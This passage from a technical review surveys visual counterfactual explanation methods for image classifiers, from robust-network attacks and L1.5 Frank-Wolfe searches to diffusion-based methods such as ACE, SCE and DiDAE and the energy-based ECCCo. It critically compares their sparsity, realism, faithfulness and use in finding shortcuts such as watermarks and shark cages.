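| ImageNet | Ordinary | 65.6 | 0.0004 |
| | Randomized smoothing | – | 0.0022 |
| | Woods and colleagues | 42.2 | 0.0053 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.2 | 0.0013 |
| | Adversarially trained by Mądry's group | 90.9 | 0.0124 |
| | Woods and colleagues | 68.4 | 0.0197 |

Both of Woods and colleagues' networks in the table combine the penalty with adversarial training. On ImageNet, their network's ARA is 2.4 times that of randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the answers. That ratio may overstate the advantage, because smoothing has a guarantee against all attacks up to a certain size, whereas their figure reflects only the attack they ran.

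On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, their network makes about three and a half times as many mistakes as the one from Mądry's group. It is more accurate only against attacks with an RMSE above about 0.013.

With $z = 1$, the penalty is proportional to the L1 norm of the gradient, which we expect to favour sparse maps. Woods and colleagues mostly used $z = 2$ instead, because it made the network much more robust. On CIFAR-10, both versions were about 81 percent accurate, but the ARA was 0.0069 with $z = 1$ and 0.0124 with $z = 2$.

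The less accurate networks gave clearer explanations. With adversarial training alone, the same type of network reached 87.4 percent accuracy, but its "car" and "cat" versions of an example image looked much alike. The network with 68.4 percent accuracy produced distinct features for each class. The experimenters judged this themselves from example pictures, and such judgements can differ. When two people judged whether attacks had changed the class of CIFAR-10 images, they agreed on only 72 of the 106 images they both saw.

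A method from 2020 suggests that the loss of accuracy can be much smaller. Augustin, Meinke and Hein, in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, introduced RATIO, which adds a second kind of adversarial training on unrelated images $u$ that belong to none of the classes:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon_1} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{u} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon_2} L(\theta, u + \delta, \text{uniform}) \Big].$$

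"Uniform" means the network should give every class the same probability, even after an attack meant to make it confident. A RATIO network was 93.5 percent accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.2 percent for an ordinary one. An adversarially trained network with the same accuracy under attack, about 70 percent, reached only 90.8 percent on unaltered images. However, these attacks were small, with an L2 length of 0.5, or an RMSE of 0.009.

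Augustin and colleagues define a visual counterfactual as the image within a chosen L2 distance that gets the highest confidence for the target class. In one ordinary network, a change of L2 length 0.5 produced almost complete confidence in either "ship" or "car" but added only noise to the image. In the RATIO network, high confidence usually came with visible features of the target class, such as pointed ears for cats or antlers for deer.

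### A norm between L1 and L2

RATIO and the explanations of Woods and colleagues both limit the L2 size of the change, and on large photographs this alters much of the background. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, show a cougar turning into a cheetah while the scenery around it changes too. The reason is easiest to see for a linear score with weights $w$. For $p > 1$, the best change within a limit on the $L_p$ norm is proportional, in each pixel, to

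$$|w_i|^{1/(p-1)}.$$

With $p = 2$, a background pixel with a tenth of the weight of a pixel on the animal changes a tenth as much. A photograph can have tens of thousands of such background pixels, so these small changes add up. As $p$ approaches 1, nearly all of the change moves to the pixels with the largest weights. Boreiko and colleagues found that L1 changes were too sparse, leaving single pixels in extreme, unnatural colours.

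They therefore chose $p = 1.5$, which makes the exponent 2 and gives the background pixel only a hundredth of the change. In the earlier three-feature example, the smallest L1.5 change is (0.44, 0.11, 0.03), between the L1 solution (0.5, 0, 0) and the L2 solution (0.38, 0.19, 0.10). None of the L1.5 entries is zero, so "sparse" here means that the change is concentrated on a few pixels, not limited to them.

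Projected gradient descent needs a quick way to move a point back inside the limit, and none is available for L1.5. The Frank-Wolfe algorithm avoids the problem by never leaving the allowed set. The version of Boreiko and colleagues, Auto-Frank-Wolfe, repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient $w$ of the target class's log probability at the current image $x^k$.
2. Pretend that the log probability is linear with this gradient, and find the best allowed image $s^k$. Its difference from the original image at pixel $i$ is
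$$\delta_i = \min\left\{ r_i, \left( \frac{|w_i|}{1.5\,\mu} \right)^{2} \right\} \mathrm{sign}(w_i),$$
where $r_i$ is the distance from the original pixel value to black or white, and $\mu$ is set so that the change uses up the size limit.
3. Move part of the way there: $x^{k+1} = (1 - \gamma^k)\, x^k + \gamma^k s^k$.

Any mixture of two allowed images is also allowed, so step 3 can't break the limit. The step size is $\gamma^k = M / (2 + \sqrt{k})$. $M$ starts at 2, and the algorithm cuts it by a quarter when progress stalls, whereas earlier versions needed the step size tuned by hand. Finding $\mu$ takes little more than sorting the pixels. Boreiko and colleagues ran 75 rounds from each of five random starts and kept the image with the highest probability.

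They compared the three norms on a robust ImageNet network:

| Measure | L1 | L1.5 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) | 22.6 | 14.8 | 15.5 |
| Overlap of the change with the object | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Rated realistic, % | 23.5 | 38.2 | 33.8 |
| Rated as adding meaningful features of the new class, % | 37.5 | 63.1 | 64.0 |
| Rated subtle yet understandable, % | 34.7 | 49.1 | 41.5 |

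The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of the changed images with those of real photographs. The overlap score measures how closely the pixels that made up 95 percent of the change match the object's outline, with 1 being a perfect match. The ratings come from 18 machine learning researchers who looked at changes to 94 images.

L1.5 clearly beats L1, but its advantage over L2 is modest. People found its pictures somewhat more realistic and subtle than those of L2 but no more meaningful, and they did not rate most of them as realistic. Boreiko and colleagues also warn that the distance score can mislead, because an attack that hardly alters a photograph leaves it looking real. On CIFAR-10 test images, an ordinary network scored 12.2 with L1.5 changes, almost as good as the 11.7 of a RATIO network. When the attacks started from unrelated images, which need substantial changes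 to resemble any of the classes, the ordinary network scored 62.7 and the RATIO network 30.4. The distances in the table therefore average both kinds of starting image.

### Watermarks and shark cages

The strongest evidence that these pictures reveal something about a network is the shortcuts Boreiko and colleagues found with them. When they changed images towards "Granny Smith", a type of apple, marks resembling text kept appearing. They found watermarks on 90 of the roughly 1,300 training images for that class, 53 of them from the photo agency iStockphoto. They then added the iStockphoto watermark to the test images. The table shows precision, the percentage of images classified as "Granny Smith" that belonged to that class.

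| Network | Without watermark | With watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | 61.1 | 43.8 |
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 90.3 | 53.2 |
| EfficientNet-B7, ordinary but more accurate | 90.3 | 68.3 |

This is better evidence of faithfulness than a rating, because it confirms a prediction about how the networks behave on other images. In another case, changing an image of a coral reef towards "tiger shark" added a shark, but changing it towards "white shark" added only a grid. Many training photographs of white sharks include parts of the diver's protective cage. Woods and colleagues had noticed a related problem in their ImageNet network, whose explanations for "great white shark" mostly added water.

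An explanation that was too sparse could have left out the cage. *Controllably Sparse Perturbations of Robust Classifiers for Explaining Predictions* (Roberts and Tsiligkaridis, 2021) also used a Frank-Wolfe method, but with an L1 limit. With that limit, the standard method changes at most one pixel per round, which is too slow for large images. The paper's version changes a chosen share of the pixels in each round, those with the largest gradients, and takes less than a second per image.

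They started from random noise and changed it so that a robust network would classify it as a white shark. The sparse changes produced a fin and the black and white pattern of the shark's body, while L2 changes seemed to add a diving cage. Someone who saw only the sparse pictures would have concluded that the network had learned what a white shark looks like. These are only a few examples, and the L1.5 changes of Boreiko and colleagues did reveal the cage. But a cage can cover the whole picture, and a method that concentrates its changes on a small area is likely to miss a shortcut that spread out.

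### Networks that are not robust

One objection is that most networks in use are not robust, so these methods explain networks that few people would choose. The ordinary ResNet50 in the table above is 76.0 percent accurate on ImageNet, and the robust one is 57.5 percent accurate. As with sparser gradient maps, if a network is retrained to get a better explanation, the explanation describes a different network, which in this case is much less accurate.

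The required robustness may be modest, at least for small images. Boreiko and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks against L2 attacks of various sizes. Training with a limit of 0.25 was enough to produce realistic changes, though 0.1 was not, and the 0.25 network was still 90.8 percent accurate. Robustness alone was not sufficient. A network trained with random noise resisted attacks slightly better than the 0.25 network, yet its counterfactuals showed few features of the target class. RATIO's results suggest that the loss of accuracy depends on the task, since it was 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.1 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

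The watermark experiment partly answers the objection. Boreiko and colleagues found the shortcut in a robust network, but its effect on precision was even larger in two ordinary ones. A robust network can therefore help people find faults that other networks have learned from similar training data, as long as they check each suspected fault on the network they care about. But it can't rule out faults in an ordinary network or explain that network's individual decisions, because the two networks may rely on different features.

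Later methods mostly try to remove the restriction to robust networks. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) uses an image generator to explain ordinary networks, but still needs a robust network to guide the changes. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) needs no robust network. Neither does *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025), which attacks a generator's compact code for the image instead of the pixels. Pixel attacks still have the advantage over all of these that they involve no second model, so any feature that appears in the picture must come from the network under study or the original photograph.

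Other researchers have changed the training or the goal. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) describes a method that trains a network on counterfactuals generated while it learns, so that its later explanations are more plausible. In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) leave out the classifier. They learn which features distinguish medical images of patients from those of healthy people and swap only those features, because they regard a classifier's shortcuts as a source of error in the resulting images. These images may show a doctor what a disease looks like, but they can't reveal that a hospital's classifier relies on a watermark.

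## How do image generators keep counterfactual images sparse and realistic?

An image generator is a second model that has learned what realistic photographs look like. It can make attacks on ordinary, non-robust networks understandable by keeping the search away from invisible noise, without changing the classifier.

### Steering a diffusion model

Most recent methods use a diffusion model, a network that has learned to remove noise from images. Its training examples are photographs $x_0$ mixed with random noise $\epsilon$:

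$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon.$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows, so the photograph gradually disappears. Once the network can estimate the noise, a program can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until a new image emerges. Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, describe how to steer this process towards a counterfactual:

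1. Add noise to the original image, but stop halfway, so that the rough layout survives and finer details can change.
2. Estimate a slightly less noisy image.
3. Shift that estimate in the direction that raises the classifier's probability for the target class.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the noise is gone.

Step 3 needs the classifier's gradient, which is of little use on a noisy image if the classifier was trained only on clean ones. DiME, the first method of this kind, therefore generated a complete clean image at every step, which took more than 12 hours for 1,000 small photographs of faces. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) introduced FastDiME, which cut this to 46 minutes. FastDiME solves the formula above for $x_0$ using the network's current noise estimate and gives the classifier the resulting rough image.

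An ordinary classifier's gradient is noisy even on clean images. Augustin and colleagues therefore use the gradient of a robust network, rotated to within 30 degrees of the gradient of the network they want to explain. A step of length 1 can then have a component of length up to 0.5 at right angles to the explained network's gradient. To a first approximation, this component changes the image without affecting the output that the image is supposed to explain.

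### Keeping most of the photograph

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, run an ordinary attack but put a diffusion model in front of the classifier. Their method, ACE, solves

$$\min_{x'} \; L\big(F_\tau(x'),\, y'\big) + \lambda\, d(x', x),$$

where $y'$ is the target class and $d$ is the L1 or L2 distance. The filter $F_\tau$ adds a little noise and removes it again, using 5 of 50 noise levels for small face images. This erases the fine patterns that attacks normally rely on, so the attack has to find a change that survives the filter.

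The filter can also make irrelevant changes, such as altering the hairstyle when only the smile should change. A second stage therefore selects the pixels that changed most and slightly expands that area to form a mask. It then runs the denoising again, replacing everything outside the mask at each step with an equally noisy copy of the original. This technique, called RePaint, leaves the final image identical to the original outside the mask.

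L1 kept edits more local than L2 did, but it didn't always make fewer meaningful changes. When ACE changed whether a person seemed to be smiling, it changed an average of 2.94 facial attributes with L1 and 2.77 with L2. On a set of sharper photographs, it changed fewer with L1, 1.56 compared with 1.87 for L2. L1 also made it harder to change the decision on ImageNet. For zebras and sorrel horses, it succeeded on 47 percent of the images, compared with 81 percent for L2.

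Weng and colleagues note that RePaint could undo the new decision, because the classifier plays no part in that stage. This rarely happened in Jeanneret and colleagues' face experiments, where the success rate for age fell from 99.55 percent before the RePaint stage to 99.35 percent after it. FastDiME avoids the problem by applying the mask during the main search. At each step in the second half of denoising, it compares its estimate of the clean image with the original and restores the original pixels where the two differ little. The remaining steps still follow the classifier's gradient, so they can compensate for any changes the mask removed.

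### Realistic images can still be adversarial

A generator excludes images that look unnatural, but a classifier can also make accidental mistakes on natural-looking ones. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue that a search for the smallest realistic change can end at one of these mistakes. They prefer a counterfactual that exposes the features a classifier uses, even if the image is ugly.

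Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) also searches through a diffusion model, but it follows the gradient of a smoother copy of the classifier. The copy has rounded activation functions and is trained to match the classifier's outputs, partly on attacked images. The search ends only when the original classifier's decision changes. SCE applies an L1 penalty and RePaint at every step, which keeps the search among images with few changed regions.

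SCE also locks the changes it has already used, so the next counterfactual must change the image in a different way. When SCE was applied to a blond-hair classifier, one counterfactual darkened the hair and another added a beard. The second shows that the classifier associates blond hair with women, which a single shortest explanation could have missed.

To find out whether such pictures are useful, the experimenters used them to repair classifiers. The procedure, counterfactual knowledge distillation, has four steps:

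1. Generate counterfactuals that change the classifier's decision.
2. Ask a teacher whether the feature that defines the class has really changed. The teacher can be a person or a classifier trained on unbiased data.
3. If only an irrelevant feature has changed, add the picture to the training set with its original label.
4. Train the classifier a little further.

The gain is the percentage of errors that this removes, measured on test images where the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Raising accuracy from 80 to 90 percent halves the errors, so the gain is 50 percent.

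One test uses Square, a set of artificial images with a small square on a plain background. The task is to judge the brightness of the square, but in training the background's brightness nearly always gives the answer, and the classifier learns to use it. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues removed parts of SCE one at a time:

| Version of SCE | Decisions changed, % | Sparsity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
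| Complete | 100 | 95.4 | 93.4 |
| No L1 penalty or RePaint | 100 | 61.7 | 68.7 |
| No diffusion model | 48.5 | 88.8 | 32.8 |
| No smooth copy | 2 | 100 | 0 |

The L1 penalty and RePaint helped with repair. The version with a perfect sparsity score was useless because it produced hardly any successful counterfactuals, and the score counts only those.

### Editing one direction instead of one region

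A mask can separate a hat from a bow tie, but not features that share the same pixels, such as a face's apparent age and its makeup. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) restricts the edit in an encoder's representation of the image instead of in its pixels. Its system, DiDAE (Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders), first converts an image $x$ into a list of numbers $z = \Phi(x)$, using an existing encoder $\Phi$ whose weights stay frozen. For photographs, $\Phi$ is CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and $z$ has 768 numbers.

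A dictionary then supplies directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ in this space, each ideally standing for one concept. The coefficient $c_k$ says how strongly direction $k$ is present in the image. An edit changes one coefficient to a new value $c'_k$ and leaves the rest of the list alone:

$$z' = z + (c'_k - c_k)\, v_k.$$

DiDAE moves the coefficient to the highest or lowest value found in a set of real images. A fixed step would hardly change some images and make others unrealistic.

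If people have labelled the concepts, the program can align the directions with those labels. Otherwise it can use the directions in which the data vary most, or a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder learns more directions than there are numbers in the list, but may use only a few of them for each image:

$$\min_{\Omega,\, C} \; \lVert Z - C\,\Omega^\top \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \lVert c_i \rVert_0 \le K \text{ for every image } i.$$

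Each row of $Z$ is one image's list of numbers minus the average list. The columns of $\Omega$ are the directions, and the rows $c_i$ of $C$ contain the coefficients. The dictionary for photographs was a public one with 6,144 directions.

Finally, a diffusion model turns $z'$ back into an image. To preserve the rest of the original image, the program works out which noise would reproduce it at each denoising step, then reuses that noise with $z'$ in place of $z$. If $z'$ is the same as $z$, this reproduces the original. After an edit, details such as pose and layout usually stay the same, but this isn't guaranteed. The process needs no gradients, so DiDAE made about 48 counterfactuals per second on Square, while SCE took about 50 seconds to make one.

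### A lasso for the directions a classifier uses

Nobody can inspect 6,144 directions for every classifier, so a common shortcut is to look at those most active in the data, but these need not affect the decision. In photographs of freight cars and passenger cars, the most active direction was "trains", which doesn't distinguish the two classes.

DiDAE instead approximates the classifier with a linear model that uses few directions. Let $y_i$ be the classifier's score for one class minus its score for the other on image $i$. Let $a_i = \hat\Omega^\top(\Phi(x_i) - \bar z)$ measure how far the image's list points along each direction, where $\bar z$ is the average list and the columns of $\hat\Omega$ are the directions scaled to length 1. The program solves

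$$\min_{\beta,\, b} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(\beta^\top a_i + b - y_i\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert_1.$$

This is the lasso, a regression with an L1 penalty, and the program solves it by repeated soft-thresholding. Directions with a non-zero $\beta_k$ become candidates. If two directions nearly always occur together, the lasso may keep only one of them, so a direction that isn't a candidate could still affect the classifier's output.

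The linear model is only an approximation, so each candidate has to pass three checks on each image:

1. **The edit must be large enough.** With $w = \hat\Omega\beta$, the linear model's score is $P(z) = w^\top z + b$, and it reaches the decision boundary after a step of $\delta^\star = -P(z)/(w^\top v_k)$. Suppose $P(z) = 2$ and $w^\top v_k = -0.5$, so the coefficient must rise by 4. If it is now 1 and the highest value in the real images is 6, the edit can go ahead. If the highest value is 4, the program skips this image.
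2. **The real classifier must change its decision.** The program decodes the edited list and runs the classifier on the resulting picture.
3. **The intended coefficient must have moved.** The program encodes the new picture again and checks that $c_k$ went up or down as planned.

The program then ranks the directions by how many images passed all three checks. The checks can change the order considerably. For a classifier that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats, a direction automatically labeled "hertfordshire" passed the first check on 309 images, but only 4 passed all three. A direction for water jets passed the first check on 444 images, the second on 109 and the third on 92.

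### The empty railway track

The freight-car classifier was a linear model on top of DINOv3, a different network from CLIP, and was trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Only four directions had any flips that passed every check. The first, "bin", changed the body of the car, so it was a legitimate reason for the decision. The second, "tracks", had 40 flips. The third was graffiti, a shortcut that other researchers had already reported for freight cars.

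The label "tracks" was misleading because the direction represented a central view down a receding track, often with no car in it, and rails elsewhere in a picture did not activate it. The classifier classified these empty tracks as freight cars. One of the experimenters marked the direction as a shortcut, and the team used its counterfactuals to repair the classifier. The table compares this repair with three others by accuracy averaged over groups of test images with and without the shortcut.

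| Task | Shortcut | Before, % | After, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight or passenger car | View down a track | 96.4 | 97.2 |
| Fireboat or lifeboat | Water jet, planted | 95.5 | 98.1 |
| Crocodile or lizard | Natural background | 57 | 64 |
| Artificial images of numbers | Another number, planted | 74 | 87 |

The freight-car improvement is too small to prove much. Before the repair, the classifier was wrong about 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars with tracks. The average weights all four groups equally, so correcting that one freight car would raise it by 0.9 points, slightly more than the whole improvement. The ranking revealed a plausible new shortcut, but the repair doesn't show that the shortcut caused many mistakes.

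The fireboat result is stronger because the experimenters created the shortcut themselves, removing training images until a water jet almost always meant "fireboat". The ranking put the water jet first. After the repair, accuracy rose by 4.7 points on images without a jet and by only 0.5 on images with one, as we would expect if the repair had weakened this shortcut. However, the test favoured the method, because the experimenters had used the dictionary's water-jet direction to choose the images. A shortcut spread over many directions, or missing from the dictionary, would be harder to find.

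### Sparse edits are not always useful ones

Bender, Kunz and colleagues also compared DiDAE with earlier methods. These are the results on Square, averaged over four runs. A decision counts as changed only if a separately trained copy of the classifier also changes its decision.

| Method | Decisions changed, % | Sparsity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastDiME | 6.9 | 87.7 | 66.3 |
| SCE | 92.1 | 84.0 | 90.6 |
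| DiME | 8.0 | 78.6 | 69.1 |
| ACE | 1.2 | 78.3 | 38.8 |
| DiDAE | 81.9 | 75.5 | 77.0 |

FastDiME had the sparsest edits but a much lower gain than SCE, while DiDAE had the least sparse edits and the second-highest gain. On images of tissue samples, DiME was the sparsest method, at 47.6, but its counterfactuals made the classifier slightly worse, with a gain of −3.9 in a single run. DiDAE had a sparsity of 31.5 and a gain of 35.0 on the same images. Sparsity and usefulness don't always conflict, though, since DiDAE scored best on both measures when the task was recognising blond hair.

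The sparsity score here is the Hoyer index of two numbers, the change in the square's brightness and the change in the background's. If all of a method's edits were alike, scores of 87.7, 84.0 and 75.5 would mean that the smaller change was about 5, 7 and 11 percent of the larger one. These differences are slight, and the score doesn't depend on which of the two changed more. An edit that alters only the square therefore gets the same perfect score as one that alters only the background, although only the second exposes the shortcut.

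A sparse edit may also fail to change the decision when the classifier relies on two features about equally. If an edit makes a blond woman's hair dark, her other features still favour "blond", and the two outcomes are almost equally likely. Changing both features is more reliable but less sparse.

The gain has weaknesses too. FastDiME removed two thirds of the errors on Square although it rarely changed a decision, so a few good pictures can be enough for a simple task. Its gain on Square was −3.3 in the 2025 benchmark, rather than 66.3, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the experimental setup. The gain also depends on the teacher, which in the main comparison was a classifier trained without the shortcut. Someone with a faulty model would rarely have such a classifier. When people labelled whole directions instead of having the teacher judge each picture, DiDAE's gain fell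 from 32.7 to 20.9 on blond hair but hardly changed on Square.

### Changes the classifier never used

The main objection to all these methods is that the generator may alter features that played no part in the decision. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) warns that an encoder from outside the classifier can introduce its own bias and that generated counterfactuals may not match the classifier's decision logic. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that if pacemakers and heart disease often occur together in a generator's training images, removing the pacemaker from an X-ray might also remove signs of the disease.

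Their own experiment shows roughly how large the effect is. They trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart, then used FastDiME to add or remove pacemakers in test images. When all the training patients with an enlarged heart had pacemakers, the edits changed the classifier's confidence by an average of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. When only half of those patients had pacemakers, the edits still changed it by 0.12, although that classifier had little reason to rely on pacemakers. The increases and decreases nearly cancelled out, so the edits probably disturbed other details rather than consistently adding or removing the disease.

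DiDAE's checks answer part of the objection. The real classifier must change its decision on the finished image, which should rule out directions that matter only in the linear approximation. Encoding the image again also rules out cases where the intended concept moved the wrong way. Neither check shows that the intended concept caused the flip. The re-encoding check tests only whether one coefficient moved in the right direction, however slightly, and does not test what else changed. It also uses the same encoder that guided the generator, so it would not detect an error shared by the encoder and generator.

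In the railway case, Bender, Kunz and colleagues report that the track edits often rebuilt the whole scene instead of adding rails to it. If the car disappears, the decision could flip because of the track or because the car is missing, and a classifier with only two classes must assign one of them even to a scene without a car. One could test whether the track is responsible by pasting a receding track into real photographs and leaving the cars untouched. One could also make equally large edits along directions that the lasso had rejected and count how often the decision changed.

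Bender, Kunz and colleagues rely most on the gain, because their other scores can't detect a meaningless pattern that fools every network trained on the same data. They argue that a classifier would learn nothing from such a pattern, which may be too optimistic. Only a third of DiME's successful flips on Square also worked on the second classifier, yet training on DiME's pictures removed 69 percent of the errors. The third that worked on both may have been enough, but training on misleading patterns with correct labels also resembles adversarial training, which can change the features a network uses. In either case, a high gain shows that the pictures as a set helped to repair the classifier, but it doesn't show that each picture is a faithful explanation.

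Tests on real photographs avoid the generator. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed that many of ACE's counterfactuals made people look older by adding a frown. They then photographed one person without and then with a frown, and the classifier's answer changed from young to old. It also classified an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling. These were single demonstrations, but they show that the classifier responds to such features in real faces.

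Another approach is to edit the classifier's internal features. Khan, Tariq and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Counterfactual Visual Explanations (FCVE)*, train a decoder to rebuild images from the last convolutional layer of a classifier. A companion model predicts which of that layer's filters to strengthen so that the classifier outputs another class, and the decoder turns the altered values into an image. As evidence of faithfulness, they cite an earlier study in which disabling 31 to 44 of 512 filters greatly reduced recognition of one class but lowered overall accuracy by only 2 to 3 percent. This supports the choice of filters but doesn't test the images, which may be unreliable because the decoder learned only from unaltered values.

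FCVE's pictures of digits and clothes had by far the best realism scores of the five methods compared, but they also changed the originals the most. When FCVE turned T-shirts into pullovers, the printed patterns disappeared. Khan and colleagues suggest that shape matters more to the classifier than pattern, but the decoder may just be bad at reproducing patterns. Decoding the same T-shirts with unaltered filters would help to settle this. If the patterns disappear there too, the decoder is causing the loss, and it isn't evidence about the classifier.

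*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) builds the classifier into the image generator, where users can switch named concepts on and off. This suits someone designing a new system, but it can't explain a decision that a separate classifier has already made.

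## Does a counterfactual show what the model has learned?

Every valid counterfactual changes the network's output, whether it came from a plain search, an attack or an image generator. Validity therefore can't show whether a counterfactual reflects what the network has learned or exploits an accident. Altmeyer and colleagues demonstrated this with their three ways of turning a 9 into a 7. To choose between such counterfactuals, they compare each one with the inputs that the network itself associates with the target class.

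A counterfactual is plausible if it could have come from $p(x \mid y^+)$, the distribution of real inputs in the target class $y^+$. A network with weights $\theta$ learns its own version of this distribution, $p_\theta(x \mid y^+)$, and a counterfactual is faithful if it could have come from the learned version. In *Do Joint Energy-Based Models Produce More Plausible Counterfactual Explanations?*, Pezzali (2024) gives the example of a classifier that has learned that tall applicants usually get loans. A faithful counterfactual for a refused applicant would increase the applicant's height.

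### Drawing samples from a classifier

A classifier contains no list of typical inputs, but a program can derive one from its scores. Altmeyer and colleagues define the energy of an input as minus its score for the target class, before the network converts scores into probabilities. They treat low-energy inputs as common and high-energy inputs as rare:

$$\mathcal{E}_\theta(x \mid y^+) = -f_{y^+}(x), \qquad p_\theta(x \mid y^+) \propto e^{-\mathcal{E}_\theta(x \mid y^+)}.$$

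To draw a sample, the program starts from a random input and repeats the step

$$x_{j+1} = x_j - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2} \nabla_x \mathcal{E}_\theta(x_j \mid y^+) + \epsilon\, r_j,$$

where $r_j$ is random noise. The gradient moves the input towards a higher score for the class, and the noise keeps every run from ending at the same point. After 500 steps, the program keeps the result. The unfaithfulness of a counterfactual is its average distance from several such samples. Its implausibility is its average distance from real examples of the target class, so the two scores differ only in what they compare the counterfactual with.

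A weakness of this definition is that two models can behave identically and still count as having learned different things. In the loan model, if the score for "approve" is the loan score and the score for "refuse" is 0, the energy of "approve" falls without limit as income rises, so the samples drift towards ever richer applicants. Adding $-0.01 \times (\text{income} - 50)^2$ to both scores makes the samples gather around an income of £60,000 instead. Yet every applicant gets the same decision with the same confidence as before, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. Ordinary training depends only on the probabilities, so it leaves the part shared by all of a network's scores largely undetermined.

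### Three penalties

Altmeyer and colleagues call their method ECCCo, for Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals. It solves

$$\min_{x'} \; L\big(f(x'), y^+\big) + \lambda_1\, d(x, x') + \lambda_2\, \mathcal{E}_\theta(x' \mid y^+) + \lambda_3\, \Omega(x').$$

The first term is the classification loss for the target class. The distance $d$ keeps the change small, as in the method of Wachter and colleagues, but it doesn't measure how many features change. The energy term pulls the counterfactual towards inputs that the network scores highly for the class.

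The last term, $\Omega$, penalises uncertainty using conformal prediction, which gives an input a set of possible labels instead of one. The program sets aside some labelled examples and records, for each, 1 minus the network's probability for the correct label. It finds a threshold that most of these values, say 90 percent, don't exceed. If the threshold is 0.7, a new input keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.3. An input with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 keeps both labels, while one with 0.95 and 0.05 keeps only the more likely one. $\Omega$ is a smoothed count of the labels kept, so it pushes the counterfactual away from inputs that could belong to either class.

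The energy term accounts for most of the method's improvement in faithfulness. On two datasets about housing and credit, removing the conformal term changed the average unfaithfulness by at most 0.01. Removing the energy term instead gave almost the same scores as the method of Wachter and colleagues.

### Where faithfulness and plausibility diverge

The tests used three artificial datasets, three about housing or credit, and two of images. The competing methods were that of Wachter and colleagues, REVISE, and Schut, which is named after its first author. REVISE searches the compressed representation of a second model that has learned what the data look like. Schut repeatedly changes influential features until the network's confidence is high.

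The table gives results for California housing data, averaged over five networks of each type. The ordinary network was trained only to classify, while the joint energy model was also trained to give real examples a lower energy than its own samples.

| Network | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility | L1 size | Features unchanged, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ECCCo | 3.71 | 1.98 | 4.77 | 1 |
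| | REVISE | 3.98 | 0.61 | 5.42 | 0 |
| | Schut | 4.02 | 1.20 | 1.55 | 58 |
| | Wachter | 4.06 | 1.16 | 1.05 | 1 |
| Joint energy | ECCCo | 1.41 | 0.71 | 2.28 | 0 |
| | REVISE | 1.42 | 0.63 | 5.29 | 0 |
| | Schut | 1.61 | 1.13 | 3.08 | 31 |
| | Wachter | 1.72 | 1.02 | 1.23 | 1 |

On the ordinary network, the most faithful counterfactuals were also the least plausible. REVISE's were by far the most plausible, but their realism came from its second model, and 26 percent of its attempts failed to change the decision. On the joint energy model, ECCCo's counterfactuals were almost as plausible as REVISE's. Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo gives plausible results if and only if the network has learned plausible explanations.

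On the ordinary network, ECCCo's advantage in faithfulness over the method of Wachter and colleagues is only about 9 percent. The test also favours ECCCo, because ECCCo searches for low energy and the score measures the distance to low-energy samples. On handwritten digits, the differences nearly disappear. For a simple network, Altmeyer and colleagues report an unfaithfulness of 0.243 for ECCCo and between 0.247 and 0.248 for the three rivals, while ECCCo's digits were the least plausible. A variant that searches a simplified version of the data produced much more plausible digits.

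Faithfulness in this sense conflicts with keeping the change small. On the ordinary network, ECCCo's changes were 4.5 times as large as those made by Wachter and colleagues' method, because the energy term pulls the input well past the decision boundary. The sparsest method, Schut, was only slightly more faithful than the least faithful one. The other three methods changed nearly every feature, probably because they used plain gradient descent.

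The larger change is the better explanation for some questions but not others. A refused applicant usually wants to know what would have been enough to get the loan, and a small change shows that. An auditor who wants to know what the network has learned to associate with a good borrower would learn more from ECCCo.

### Training networks to have better counterfactuals

If plausible explanations depend on the network, changing its training might improve them. Pezzali tested this with joint energy models and found no clear link. The models' valid counterfactuals were more plausible than those from ordinary training in two of eight combinations of dataset and network, less plausible in two, and not clearly different in four. For each combination, Pezzali also trained ten joint energy models and measured the correlation between how well they generated data and how implausible their counterfactuals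 were. The correlations ranged from −0.63 to 0.51, and with only ten models each, even the largest could be due to chance. Pezzali left the counterfactual search at its default settings, so a poor search may explain some of the failures.

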